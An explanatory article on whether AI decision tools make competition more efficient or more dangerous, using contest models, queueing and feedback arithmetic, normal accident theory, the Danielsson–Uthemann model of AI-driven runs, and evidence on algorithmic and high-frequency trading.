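# Does AI decision support make competition more efficient or more dangerous?

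## What do AI decision tools change in a competition, and when does it become a race?

AI decision tools are computer programs that do part of the work of making a decision. Some forecast what will happen or rank the options for a person, while others pick an option and carry it out. Investment firms use them to trade, online shops to set prices, and armed forces to sort intelligence and plan operations. Their rivals can buy or build similar tools. Supporters expect better decisions and stronger competition. Critics expect rivals to keep matching each other's speed until none has an advantage and all have less time to catch mistakes. The same tool can lead to either result, depending largely on how the competition rewards the people who use it.

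### From advice to automatic action

Decision support is software that forecasts, ranks options or recommends an action to a person who decides. An automated decision is a choice that software makes and carries out without a person approving it each time. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) makes a similar distinction, defining automation as a device independently doing something that a human used to do.

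AI decision tools range from those that only forecast to those that act alone, with several arrangements in between. With advice, a person sees the software's recommendation and chooses freely. With approval, the software proposes a specific action, which happens only if someone agrees. With a veto, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. With no human step, the software acts within limits that people set beforehand. The examples below are typical forms, not particular products.

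| | Trading | Pricing | Military planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A program forecasts share prices; a trader decides what to buy | A program estimates how many customers a price rise would lose; a manager sets the price | A program ranks supply routes; a staff officer picks one |
| Approval | A program drafts an order; a trader releases it | A program drafts a price list; a manager signs it off | A program proposes a drone's flight plan; a commander authorises it |
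| Veto | An order goes out after ten seconds unless a trader cancels it | New prices take effect at midnight unless a manager blocks them | A defence system fires at an incoming missile unless an operator aborts |
| No human step | A program places and cancels orders by itself | A program resets prices every few minutes | A program redirects surveillance drones as conditions change |

Requiring a person's approval and giving them a veto can look the same on an organisation chart, but if the responsible person is asleep, an action that needs approval doesn't happen, while one that can only be vetoed goes ahead.

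One system can also combine several of these arrangements. Engineers long ranked automation on a ten-point scale from full human control to full machine control. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out into stages that a designer can automate to different degrees. They also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing it. For example, a trader who once read company accounts and now reads a ranked list of ten shares still makes the choice, but only from those ten.

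British finance shows how widely firms can adopt such tools while people still make the final decision. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Only 2% gave the agents high autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) describes the survey results similarly.

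These percentages are rough because only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire and their answers were self-reported. They also concern the newer AI agents, not the conventional trading programs that have placed orders without a human step for many years. An earlier round of the survey counted uses of AI instead of firms. The Stack reported that 55% of the uses in that round involved some automated decision-making and 2% involved fully autonomous decisions. About a quarter of that 55% could make a range of decisions alone but needed a person for critical or ambiguous ones.

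### Loops and slack

Traders, sellers and commanders all work in decision loops, meaning they repeatedly observe, decide, act and see the result. A shop manager who checks competitors' prices on Monday, adjusts the shop's prices on Tuesday and reads the sales figures on Friday completes one loop a week. Software can complete the same loop every few minutes, so a bad price lasts minutes instead of days. But a competing manager who still responds to prices each Monday may find that they have changed a hundred times since the last check.

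The slow shop has slack that the fast one has given up. Slack is spare time, capital, stock or attention that lets a system absorb an error or a shock. A week between price changes gives someone time to notice a misplaced decimal point in a supplier's file. A trading firm has slack if it holds more cash than it needs for an ordinary day, and an army has it if it keeps a reserve unit idle. Slack looks like waste when nothing goes wrong. Its value depends on how often shocks arrive and how far they spread, which in turn depends on feedback, delay and the links between the parties.

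AI decision tools can speed up analysis without forcing faster decisions. If a forecasting tool gives a commander an answer in an hour instead of a day, the commander can spend the other 23 hours thinking. Whether the commander does so depends largely on what the opponent does with the same tool.

### When a competition becomes a race

A race is a competition in which the reward depends on being ahead of rivals, so if everyone improves equally, their ranking stays the same. Much competition is not a race. A grocer whose software predicts demand for milk throws less of it away, and keeps that saving even after every other grocer buys the same software. Two trading firms chasing the same underpriced share are in a race, because the slower one misses the bargain. A buyer can tell which case applies by asking whether the tool would still be profitable if every rival had it.

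Most cases fall somewhere in the middle, and a formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a way to place them. For rival economies building advanced AI, each side's payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. If both sides improve by 10, each gains 10 when ψ is 0 and 5 when ψ is 0.5. When ψ is 1, the improvements cancel out, and when it is above 1, both sides end up worse off than before.

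The same work argues that a side which pauses for safety loses ground if its opponent continues, so both cut safety effort towards the lowest level they can tolerate. This follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for accidents. It treats strategic defeat as an immediate risk and misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues the wrong goals, as a future one. A government that expected an accident next year would weigh these risks differently.

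The pattern also appears outside finance and war. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models professors who use AI to raise the visible output of their research assistants, who are competing for admission to doctoral programmes. Each professor who does this makes admission harder for the other professors' assistants. Once every professor uses AI, applicants need more output to keep the same relative position, and competition cancels the gains. This is a theoretical result, so it shows how such a trap can arise but not how often one does.

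### A contest in numbers

The economist Gordon Tullock supplied the standard way to calculate what such a fight costs. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalled that economists in the 1960s treated monopoly profits as a transfer from customers to firms, with no loss to society. Tullock replied that people spend real resources on winning transfers and on preventing them, as when a thief invests in stealing and the victim in protection. A firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 by forcing out its competitors would be willing to spend $99 to do it. Economists came to call such spending rent-seeking, especially when the prize is a government privilege.

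*Efficient Rent Seeking* (Tullock, 2001), an essay first published in 1980, disputed many writers' assumption that contestants always spend the full value of the prize. Tullock modeled the contest as a lottery in which each contestant buys as many tickets as it likes and one randomly drawn ticket wins. A contestant's chance of winning therefore equals its share of all the tickets.

Suppose two sides, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. If A puts in effort *a* and B puts in effort *b*, A's chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and A's expected net return is 100 times that chance, minus the cost of the effort. A adds effort until one more unit brings in only as much as it costs. That extra unit is worth 100 × *b*/(*a* + *b*)². If effort costs each side 1 per unit, both stop at 25 units, since 100 × 25/50² = 1. Each side then has an even chance of winning and an expected net return of 25.

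If a decision tool halves A's cost of effort, A's chance of winning becomes two thirds. This follows from the general solution for unequal rivals derived in Corchón's *The theory of contests*. With two sides and equal prizes, A's chance is B's unit cost divided by the sum of both unit costs, here 1/1.5. Each side's net return is then 100 times the square of its chance.

| | Neither has the tool | Only A has it | Both have it |
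|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, A and B | 25 and 25 | 44.4 and 22.2 | 50 and 50 |
| Total effort | 50 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Spending on effort, A and B | 25 and 25 | 22.2 and 22.2 | 25 and 25 |
| Chance of winning, A and B | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Net return if the tool is free | 25 and 25 | 44.4 and 11.1 | 25 and 25 |
| Net return if the tool costs 5 | 25 and 25 | 39.4 and 11.1 | 20 and 20 |

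Being the only user of the tool is very profitable and leaves the rival much worse off. Once B has the tool too, effort is double its original level, spending returns to 25 each, and both sides net what they did before either had it. Their net returns to its original level whatever the starting figures, because in Corchón's solution for equal rivals, total spending does not depend on the unit cost. When a unit of effort gets cheaper, each side buys more units.

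Charging for the tool leaves both sides worse off. At a price of 5, A does better by adopting whether B holds back (39.4 against 25) or adopts (20 against 11.1). The same is true for B, so both buy the tool and end up with 20 instead of 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than joint restraint would. It persists at any price up to 13.9. If a vendor charged just under that, each side would be left with little more than 11.1, and neither could do better by cancelling alone.

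The 5 does not have to be a payment to a vendor. Suppose that each side can halve its cost of effort by abolishing an approval step, and that the mistakes the approver used to catch cost 5 on average. The bottom row of the table then describes a race that removes slack. Both sides remove the approver, even though both know what the mistakes will cost, because either side would do worse if it alone kept the check.

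An informal truce is fragile in this model because, as Corchón explains, if neither side makes any effort, either one can take the whole prize with a tiny amount. That fits a market where the fastest order wins. It fits less well where a small advantage changes little, and Corchón also describes contests in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts, not their ratio.

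### Three meanings of "efficient"

People who call these tools efficient may be making any of three claims, and the example separates them.

They may mean that the tool makes effort cheaper for its user. The example assumes this, since a unit of effort costs half as much as before. Vendors can demonstrate this figure more easily than any other, but it is almost no help in predicting whether the user will end up richer.

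A more efficient contest may mean one that wastes less, measured by how much of the prize the rivals use up fighting over it. Without the tool, they spend a total of 50 on a prize worth 100. When only A has the tool, the total falls to 44.4, because B partly gives up and A doesn't need to press as hard. When both have it, the total returns to 50, or 60 including the two tools at 5 each. The tool can therefore reduce waste while only one side has it, but increase waste once both do.

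Or they may mean that customers or society are better off. That depends on what the effort does for people outside the contest, and the case for automation is strongest here. When both rivals adopt the tools, total effort rises from 50 to 100, while together they pay only 10 more, for the tools. If each of the 50 extra units is worth more than 0.2 to outsiders, society gains even though both rivals lose. The threshold is lower still if most of the price is profit for the vendor, because profit is a transfer and uses up no resources.

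A stricter test compares the contest with having no contest at all, for instance awarding the prize by a coin toss. Without tools, the rivals spend 50 to produce 50 units, so each unit must be worth at least 1 to outsiders for the contest to be worth holding. With tools, they spend 60 to produce 100 units, so each unit must be worth at least 0.6. If a unit is worth between 0.2 and 0.6, the tools make the contest better for society, but having no contest would be better still.

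Effort spent on delivering faster could easily meet these standards. Effort that only moves a firm forward in a queue may be worth nothing to anyone else, and sabotage does harm. How much traders' races for speed cost other investors is an empirical question.

Tullock did not regard competition in general as waste. In *The Rent-Seeking Society*, Tullock (2005) declined to call the rivalry between soap makers rent-seeking, although their advertisements partly cancel each other out, because the selling effort also speeds up small improvements in the soap. Highway billboards were a clearer case of waste. Legislation shrank all the advertisers' signs together, replacing large billboards along American interstates with small plaques on a shared board. Drivers got the same information at lower cost, and as far as Tullock knew, the advertisers were content.

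Tullock concluded that the waste in a patent race "might go either way", because companies may spend too much or invest too late. He imagined an invention worth $1 million that three companies pursue in secret. One spends $1 million and wins the patent, while the others spend $800,000 each and get nothing, so together they have spent $2.6 million on an invention worth $1 million. But if each company expects the other two to compete and puts its own chance of winning at one in three, all three may wait, and the invention comes too late. Corchón argues that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights and might well subsidise research contests.

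### How far the numbers carry

The total spending of 50 is specific to this contest. Adding equal rivals raises it. In Corchón's formula, ten rivals spend a total of 90 to compete for the prize of 100, and each nets 1. Spending falls when luck matters more. If the chance of winning depends on the square root of each side's effort, two rivals spend only 25 in total. A tool that makes the result depend more on effort and less on luck can therefore raise spending without changing anyone's costs. Rising marginal costs lower spending. By the formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), two rivals whose costs grow with the square of effort spend a quarter of the prize. Lockard and Tullock (2001), in *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, wrote that total investment might be much less or much more than the prize, depending on the structure of the contest, and that the problem seemed to affect almost all economic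 competition.

Real people also depart from the calculation. In *That's the ticket*, Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019) had students in Britain and the United States bid in groups of four for a prize of 160 pence, where the theory predicts bids of 30. Under the usual instructions the average bid was 51.7, so a typical group paid about 207 for a prize of 160. When the experimenters ran the contest as a raffle with numbered tickets, the average fell to 40.7. Their review of 37 earlier papers found overbidding in nearly all of them. This favours decision support, since software that got its users to bid the predicted 30 would save each group a good deal of money. Outside the laboratory, however, Dickson and coauthors note that spending tends to look small relative to the prizes. They suggest that an extra unit of money matters less to people as the sums grow, which would lead them to spend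 a larger share of the prize's value when competing for small prizes than for large ones.

The example also assumes that both sides know what the prize is worth. If both think it is worth 200 when it is worth 100, each spends 50 and nets nothing. Better forecasts would prevent that loss, and both sides would keep the benefit. Corchón also allows effort to enlarge the prize. If every unit of effort adds 0.2 to the prize, the prize grows to 112.5 when effort costs 1 per unit and to 133.3 when both sides use the tool. Each side still nets 25 in both cases, before paying for the tool, because the rivals spend the whole increase on competing.

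Assuming that the rivals are equally strong is another simplification. If A starts with half of B's costs and a tool halves both, the odds stay at two to one in A's favor and nothing else about the rivalry changes. If the tool helps B more and brings the two level, spending rises from 44.4 to 50, because rivals spend more when they are evenly matched. Tools that anyone can buy could have this effect where they help weaker firms most, and those firms' customers might benefit.

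The most serious omission is accidents, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) includes in a game about AI development. In each round, two companies choose between a safe step, which moves them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company that always takes the unsafe step covers 13.5, while one that always takes the safe step covers 9. Each unsafe step adds to a risk that takes effect only at the end, when an unlucky company loses the prize and everything it earned along the way. In any single round, the unsafe step looks better whatever the rival does.

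Accidents that harm outsiders also affect whether adoption benefits society. Suppose that joint adoption of the tool in the earlier contest brings a one in a hundred chance of a failure costing outsiders 1,000. The expected loss is 10, equal to the combined cost of the two tools, so each extra unit of effort must be worth 0.4 instead of 0.2 for society to break even. Both rivals still buy the tool because this loss doesn't change their own costs or gains.

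## How can faster decisions make a whole system fragile, or steadier?

The contest between A and B assumed a small chance of a failure that harms outsiders. Such a failure can arise from the way the parts of a market interact, even when every tool does what its owner wants and every separate decision is good. Systemic fragility is the tendency of a whole system to turn a small shock into a large failure. Lost slack, feedback, similarity and tight coupling can each produce it. Faster decisions can worsen all four, though they can also relieve some of them.

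### A queue without slack

Suppose a compliance officer checks a trading firm's orders before they go out. Each check takes three minutes on average, so the officer can handle 20 orders an hour. If orders arrive at random and checks vary widely in length (the gaps between orders and the lengths of the checks both follow exponential distributions), the average time from arrival to release is the average checking time divided by (1 − utilisation), where utilisation is the share of the officer's day spent on checks.

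| Orders per hour | Utilisation | Average time to release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes (2 × checking time) |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes (5 ×) |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes (20 ×) |

Going from 10 orders an hour to 16 adds nine minutes to the average wait, and another three an hour add 45 minutes. A manager who measures only idle time will see the whole change as an improvement. If orders then rise by 5%, the average wait grows by 19 seconds at 50% utilisation, but at 95% it climbs towards 20 hours, although the surge would have to last a long time for the wait to reach that level.

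Decision support can reduce these delays. Orders wait because they arrive at irregular intervals and take varying amounts of time to check. Software that made every check take exactly three minutes would halve the waiting time, even though the average check would be no quicker. Software that halved the checking time would reduce delays much further. With 19 orders an hour, the officer would be busy less than half the time, and the average time to release would drop from an hour to just under three minutes.

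The firm may not keep that slack, however, because in a race, leaving its officer half idle means paying for spare capacity that its rivals do without. If it sends twice as many orders through, utilisation goes back to 95%. Orders take 30 minutes instead of 60, so the firm is still better off on an ordinary day, but a 5% surge overwhelms the officer just as it did before.

### Shocks that repeat themselves

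A fall in price can cause more selling. Suppose a 1% fall leads to sales that push the price down by a further g%, and each further fall has the same proportional effect. The total percentage fall is 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is less than 1. A 1% fall grows to 2% if g is 0.5, 5% if g is 0.8 and 20% if g is 0.95. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the price keeps falling until something outside this cycle stops it, such as a buyer with cash.

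Borrowing is a common source of this feedback. A fund that holds shares worth 100 and owes 80 has capital of 20, so its ratio of assets to capital is five. If the shares lose 1%, the fund has 99 in assets and 19 in capital, and must sell 4 to restore that ratio. If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.2%, the sale lowers it by another 0.8%, so g is about 0.8 and the total fall is about 5%. A fund with a ratio of three would sell only 2, which makes g about 0.4 and the total fall about 1.7%. In a thinner market, where each unit sold lowers the price by 0.25%, g reaches 1 for the fund with a ratio of five.

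The formula does not include speed, so with g at 0.8, the price falls 5% whether each round of selling takes a day or a second, as long as nobody steps in to buy. But a pension fund that needs a day to raise cash can start buying when the price is down 1.8% in the slow market, and only after it has fallen the full 5% in the fast one.

### Traders who act alike

Selling does less damage if other people are buying at the same time. Suppose 100 traders each place an order with a typical size of 1, equally likely to be a purchase or a sale. If they decide independently, most orders cancel out, and the typical size of the net order is √100, or 10. If the orders of every pair of traders have a correlation of 0.3, the typical net order is √(100 × (1 + 99 × 0.3)), or about 55, so someone else has to absorb roughly 5.5 times as much.

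With a modest correlation of 0.3, one trader's order would explain only 9% of the variation in another's, so an observer watching two firms might well conclude that they had nothing in common. Adding traders does not solve the problem. If traders are independent, the net order is typically 10% of the number of traders when there are 100 of them and 1% when there are 10,000. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 55% in both cases.

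Each trader may have a good reason to buy the same forecasting model, such as its being the best available. Similar orders are harmless when the traders are right about the news, since the price should move, but they do damage when the traders share an error or all need cash on the same day.

### Tight coupling and normal accidents

Tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads from one part of a system to the next before anyone can step in. The idea comes from normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow traced that accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one failure alone, but the combination produced readings that were correct yet misleading,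 and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half the core melted, and Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with saving the rest.

Perrow's theory is about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, delays are impossible, steps must happen in a fixed order and there is little slack. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can at least understand why it failed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term.

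He called their accidents normal because, though rare, they are built into the system. If a plant has 100 parts, and each is out of order on one day in a hundred, independently of the rest, the chance that four particular parts are out of order on the same day is one in 100 million. But there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four parts, so at least four will be out of order at once on about seven days a year. Most of the combinations are harmless, but nobody can study them all in advance.

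Coupling determines how far a harmful combination spreads. Suppose each failed part disables two more after a delay, and the operators need half an hour to work out what is wrong. They lose one part if the delay is an hour, but 15 (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) if it is ten minutes.

Perrow also described a dilemma about who should be in charge. Fast, tightly coupled processes need central control, because only the people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time to consult. Strange interactions need people close to the equipment who can work them out. An organisation can hardly do both. Perrow thought competition makes the problem worse by pushing privately run systems to operate "hotter, faster, bigger". Global financial markets were among the possible additions to the list of risky systems.

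The arrival of the year 2000 moderated that view. Many computers failed to handle the new date, and Perrow credited widespread repairs with preventing a disaster. But the failures that did occur stayed isolated, so Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

### Is the theory testable, and is there a better one?

Silvast and Kelman (2013) gave two reasons in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* for thinking that no evidence could refute normal accident theory. A plant that has run safely for 40 years does not count against the theory, because the accident may come next year. And investigators can often decide whether an accident was "normal" by choosing where to draw the boundary of the system. Silvast and Kelman still want designers to take the theory into account. Hopkins is harsher in *The limits of normal accident theory*, arguing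 that the theory's concepts are ill-defined, that it covers only a very small category of accidents and that it offers little help with policy.

The 2008 financial crisis shows how hard it can be to apply normal accident theory. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) describes the mortgage business as complex and tightly coupled, and the crisis as a component failure (unusually high defaults) that spread. In the same volume, Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, rejected this use of the theory. He blamed people in finance who knew what risks they were imposing on others, and thought that complexity and coupling only made deception easier and the damage wider. If the theory's founder and its users disagree about a case this large, the theory is unlikely to yield sharp predictions about AI trading. It can still be tested to some extent, since Perrow cites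 research by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and found support for it.

The main rival account comes from researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations. They looked at aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, power grid management and firefighting teams, and argued that some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. These organisations train hard, learn from near misses, agree at every level that safety is a goal, and keep backups. If this is right, a bank or an air force could speed up safely by becoming more disciplined.

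Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, replied that the organisations in those studies are not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so they can correct a mistake before it matters. The researchers visited aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a crew can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. In war, speed competes with safety, and the crew loses some of that freedom. The examples therefore suggest that discipline works where there is slack, but they are weak evidence that it can replace slack.

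Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. They accept that backup devices can add complexity and cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. But engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the links between parts, and a ship's designer can provide lifeboats without knowing every way the ship might sink. They say redundancy is the only engineering solution Perrow considered, which is unfair because he later recommended decoupling too, for example by moving pools of spent fuel away from reactors. Both sides therefore largely agree that looser links are valuable. Looser links reduce output or speed, however, which is a serious obstacle when a rival is unwilling to accept the same loss.

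### When delay is the danger

The strongest reply to all this is that delay itself makes systems unstable. Consider a warehouse manager who tries to keep stock at a target level. Let x(t) be the surplus on day t, with a shortage counting as negative. Each day the manager corrects by k times the surplus in the latest report, which is d days old:

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k·x(t − d)

Suppose the manager overreacts, correcting by 1.5 times the reported surplus (k = 1.5), and a surplus of 10 appears on day 0 after a long period on target.

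| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reports (d = 0) | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reports one day old (d = 1) | 10 | 10 | −5 | −20 | −12.5 | 17.5 | 36.3 |

When the reports are fresh, the manager overshoots by less each time and the stock settles. With day-old reports, the same manager keeps ordering cuts after the surplus has gone, so the swings grow without limit. In general, the stock settles if k is below 2 when reports are fresh, below 1 when they are one step old and below about 0.15 when they are ten steps old. People with old information can keep a system stable only by responding gently, so errors last longer.

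Ecologists have studied the same problem in animal populations. In 1976, Levin and May added a time lag to an equation for a population limited by crowding. Near its balance point, their equation reduces to the warehouse equation, with the strength of the crowding effect as k. *Local stability implies global stability for the 2-dimensional Ricker map* (2012) reports that many researchers had assumed a population that recovers from small disturbances will also recover from large ones, until Jiménez López found a counterexample in a related equation with a lag of at least three steps. When delays are long, a system's survival of many small shocks may therefore be weak evidence that it will survive a large one.

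Faster decisions can thus steady a system, as long as the information speeds up too. A manager who decides once a day from a report that takes an hour to compile acts on nearly fresh information. Software that decides every six minutes from the same report acts on information ten decisions old, and needs a k below 0.15 to avoid growing swings. Automating the decisions without speeding up the report could make a stable warehouse unstable.

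Speed also matters when someone has to stop a loop that has gone wrong. With k at 1.5 and reports one step old, the swings grow by about 22% a step. If a supervisor needs five minutes to intervene, the swings grow to about 2.8 times their original size when each step takes a minute, and to about 440 times when each step takes ten seconds. The faster loop has the same flaw but is more dangerous because its swings grow more before the supervisor can stop it. If a loop settles by itself, a slow supervisor does no harm.

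Stopping a loop can also do harm. Danielsson (2025) warned in *AI and financial stability* that financial institutions cannot simply turn AI off, because other systems depend on it and a shutdown might cause more disruption.

### A model of a run

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) combine precision, similarity and speed in a model of a financial crisis. After a shock, each investor either runs, by selling or withdrawing money, or stays. Running pays 0. Staying always costs c, but brings in b only if there is no crisis. A crisis happens if the share of investors who get out exceeds the system's resilience, θ, so a system with a θ of 0.4 can lose 40% of its investors and survive.

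Nobody knows θ exactly. Each investor has an estimate and runs if that estimate is low enough. An investor on the borderline treats every share of others running, from none to all, as equally likely. To that investor, the chance that the system survives is θ, and staying is worthwhile if b × θ is at least c, so the tipping point is c/b. If staying costs 5 and brings in 10 if the system survives, the tipping point is 0.5. A system that could survive losing 45% of its investors then collapses because too many of them expect the others to leave.

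AI changes this in several ways. More precise estimates leave the tipping point where it is but make the change sharper. Above it, fewer investors run needlessly, and below it nearly everyone runs. Shared data and similar models give investors a common signal to act on, so the same system may stay calm or panic depending on what each expects the others to do. Speed moves the tipping point itself. Suppose that AI investors always get out when they try, that human investors succeed with probability p, and that AI makes up a share μ of all investors. Even if everyone tries to run, only (1 − μ)p + μ of them get out, and the tipping point becomes:

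θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6, the tipping point is 0.3 when all investors are human, 0.4 when half are AI and 0.5 when all are AI. If resilience is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of a crisis rises from 30% to 50%.

Slow exits act as a buffer in this model because an investor who fails to sell leaves money in the system. The result depends on ease of exit more than on AI, so a better banking app for human customers would have the same effect. The payoff from running is also 0 whether an investor leaves first or last, so the formula omits the scramble to be first that Danielsson and Uthemann describe in words. That scramble can be expensive. According to Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, when the investment firm Archegos failed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion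 and Nomura $2.87 billion.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI amplifies excessive leverage (heavy borrowing), liquidity stress and opacity, which they regard as the causes of every modern financial crisis. None of the three has its own symbol in the model, so the connection depends on their reasoning:

- **Leverage.** Lenders demand a deposit, called margin, against risky positions. If AI sets margins too low, borrowers take larger positions just as the danger grows.
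- **Liquidity stress.** Financial firms pursue profit on ordinary days and survival in a crisis, when they hoard cash and dump risky assets. AI lets them switch in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks.
- **Opacity.** Firms that appear different may rely on similar models and the same data vendors. They may also come to trust AI because of its record in normal times, although it knows least about crises without a precedent.

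One theoretical forecast is that AI will absorb small shocks and amplify large ones, which would make markets calmer on ordinary days but crises more severe. Its proponents cite precedents such as the crash of May 2010, and experiments with simulated AI traders test parts of the forecast more directly.

### Triggers and the state of the system

Danielsson argues that "a list of triggers is not a systemic-risk analysis", because the state of the financial system matters more than the size of the shock. Warnings about AI in finance often list only triggers, such as a cyberattack, a faulty model or a collapse in AI companies' share prices. A cyberattack that would be a costly nuisance on a calm day would have made a crisis worse on 16 March 2020, when the pandemic had set off a rush for cash. A supervisor who has seen banks absorb many such attacks may therefore misjudge the effect of the next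 one.

Danielsson reduces the list to four weaknesses: attacks on markets already under stress, dependence on the same few models, private AI that exploits a fixed rulebook while supervisors work at human speed, and AI that manages banks' cash faster than officials can respond. SUERF's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* similarly considers features of AI, such as speed and uniform models, alongside established sources of risk, such as leverage and common exposures.

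The effects in the earlier calculations multiply, which supports the objection. Correlated traders produce a net order 5.5 times as large as independent ones, and the same initial fall in price ends up three times as large with the more indebted fund as with the less indebted one. If the price moves in proportion to the net order, the same news makes a market with both problems fall about 17 times as far as a market with neither.

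Danielsson argues that private AI is more likely to run when it predicts no timely help from the authorities. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose that central banks commit in advance to lending that starts automatically in a crisis. If this support were guaranteed once prices fell by a set amount, AI investors would have no reason to coordinate on strategies that pay off only after a larger drop.

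## Has faster automated trading made markets more efficient?

Stock exchanges provide a long record for checking these arguments. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Computers now handle almost all of them, and exchanges log every order to a tiny fraction of a second. The evidence that automation made markets more efficient is fairly strong, but the evidence that the accompanying race for speed did so is much weaker.

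### Quotes, spreads and stale prices

Someone who wants to sell a share immediately needs a buyer who is ready to trade. Market makers meet this need by posting a bid, the price at which they will buy, and a higher ask, the price at which they will sell. The gap between the two is the spread. If a market maker bids £9.99 for a share and asks £10.01, the spread is 2p. An investor who buys 1,000 shares pays 1p a share more than the £10 midpoint, which adds £10 to the total, and loses about the same amount when selling. A narrow spread is a common sign of liquidity, which is how easily people can trade large amounts of an asset without moving its price.

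The market maker does not keep the whole spread as profit. If news raises the share's value to £10.10, anyone who buys at £10.01 before the quote changes gains 9p a share, or £90 on 1,000 shares, and the market maker loses the same amount. Economists call such losses adverse selection. Older models explained them by private knowledge, such as a buyer's early knowledge of a takeover, but public information can cause them too. When the price of a contract on the S&P 500 index jumps in Chicago, quotes for related shares and funds around the world are out of date until the firms that posted them change them. Trading programs race to trade at the old quotes before those firms' programs cancel them.

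When a quote is out of date, trading firms race to trade on it before its owner changes or cancels it, and the winner's profit is called latency arbitrage. It is one part of high-frequency trading, automated trading that depends on reacting within milliseconds or less. Most exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival, so one firm wins even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment. If six equally fast firms race and one of them owns the quote, the owner has a one in six chance of cancelling in time.

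Market makers recover these losses from ordinary investors. Suppose 90 investors an hour each trade 1,000 shares, and the share's value jumps by 10p ten times an hour. Eight of the jumps reflect information only one trader has, and two follow public news. With a half-spread of 1p, the market maker earns 90 × £10 = £900 from the investors and loses 10 × £90 = £900 in the jumps, so it breaks even. If nobody could trade against its old quotes after public news, it would break even with a half-spread of 0.82p, and investors would pay 18% less.

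This example uses the break-even condition from *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). The condition counts every public jump as a cost to the market maker, even when it cancels its quotes in time. A firm fast enough to cancel in time could have used that speed to take other firms' stale quotes instead, so it will post quotes only if doing so is at least as profitable.

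### The case for automation

Trading programs became common on the New York Stock Exchange between 2001 and 2005. Over that period, electronic messages for large companies' shares rose from about 35 to about 250 a minute, and spreads narrowed. This is weak evidence that the programs narrowed spreads, because spreads also widen when share prices fall sharply, as prices did in 2001 and 2002, and narrow when markets recover.

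*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) uses a staggered software rollout to test whether algorithmic trading causes changes in liquidity. Until 2003, clerks on the exchange floor typed in the best bid and ask by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced software that published a new quote whenever the waiting orders changed. It switched over six large stocks on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others during the next two months and all the rest on 27 May. This allowed the researchers to compare stocks that had switched with stocks that had not, on the same days and in the same market conditions. Their sample covered 1,082 stocks over eight months.

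The software gave trading programs fresher information but did not itself trade, and message traffic in the most active fifth of stocks rose by about half. For the largest fifth, the effective half-spread, which is the gap between the midpoint of the quoted buy and sell prices and the price an investor gets, fell by 0.17 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of 1%, so an investor saved 17 cents on a $10,000 trade that would typically have cost about $3.70. The fall was slightly larger in the next two fifths. There was no reliable effect among the smallest stocks, possibly because most of them switched to the software on the last day, which left little to compare.

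Market makers also offered fewer shares at their best prices, which could have cancelled the benefit of narrower spreads for large orders. The researchers calculated that where the quoted spread narrowed by 10%, the quantity on offer fell by about 4%. A large order would still cost less to trade unless the spread on its last 4% more than tripled.

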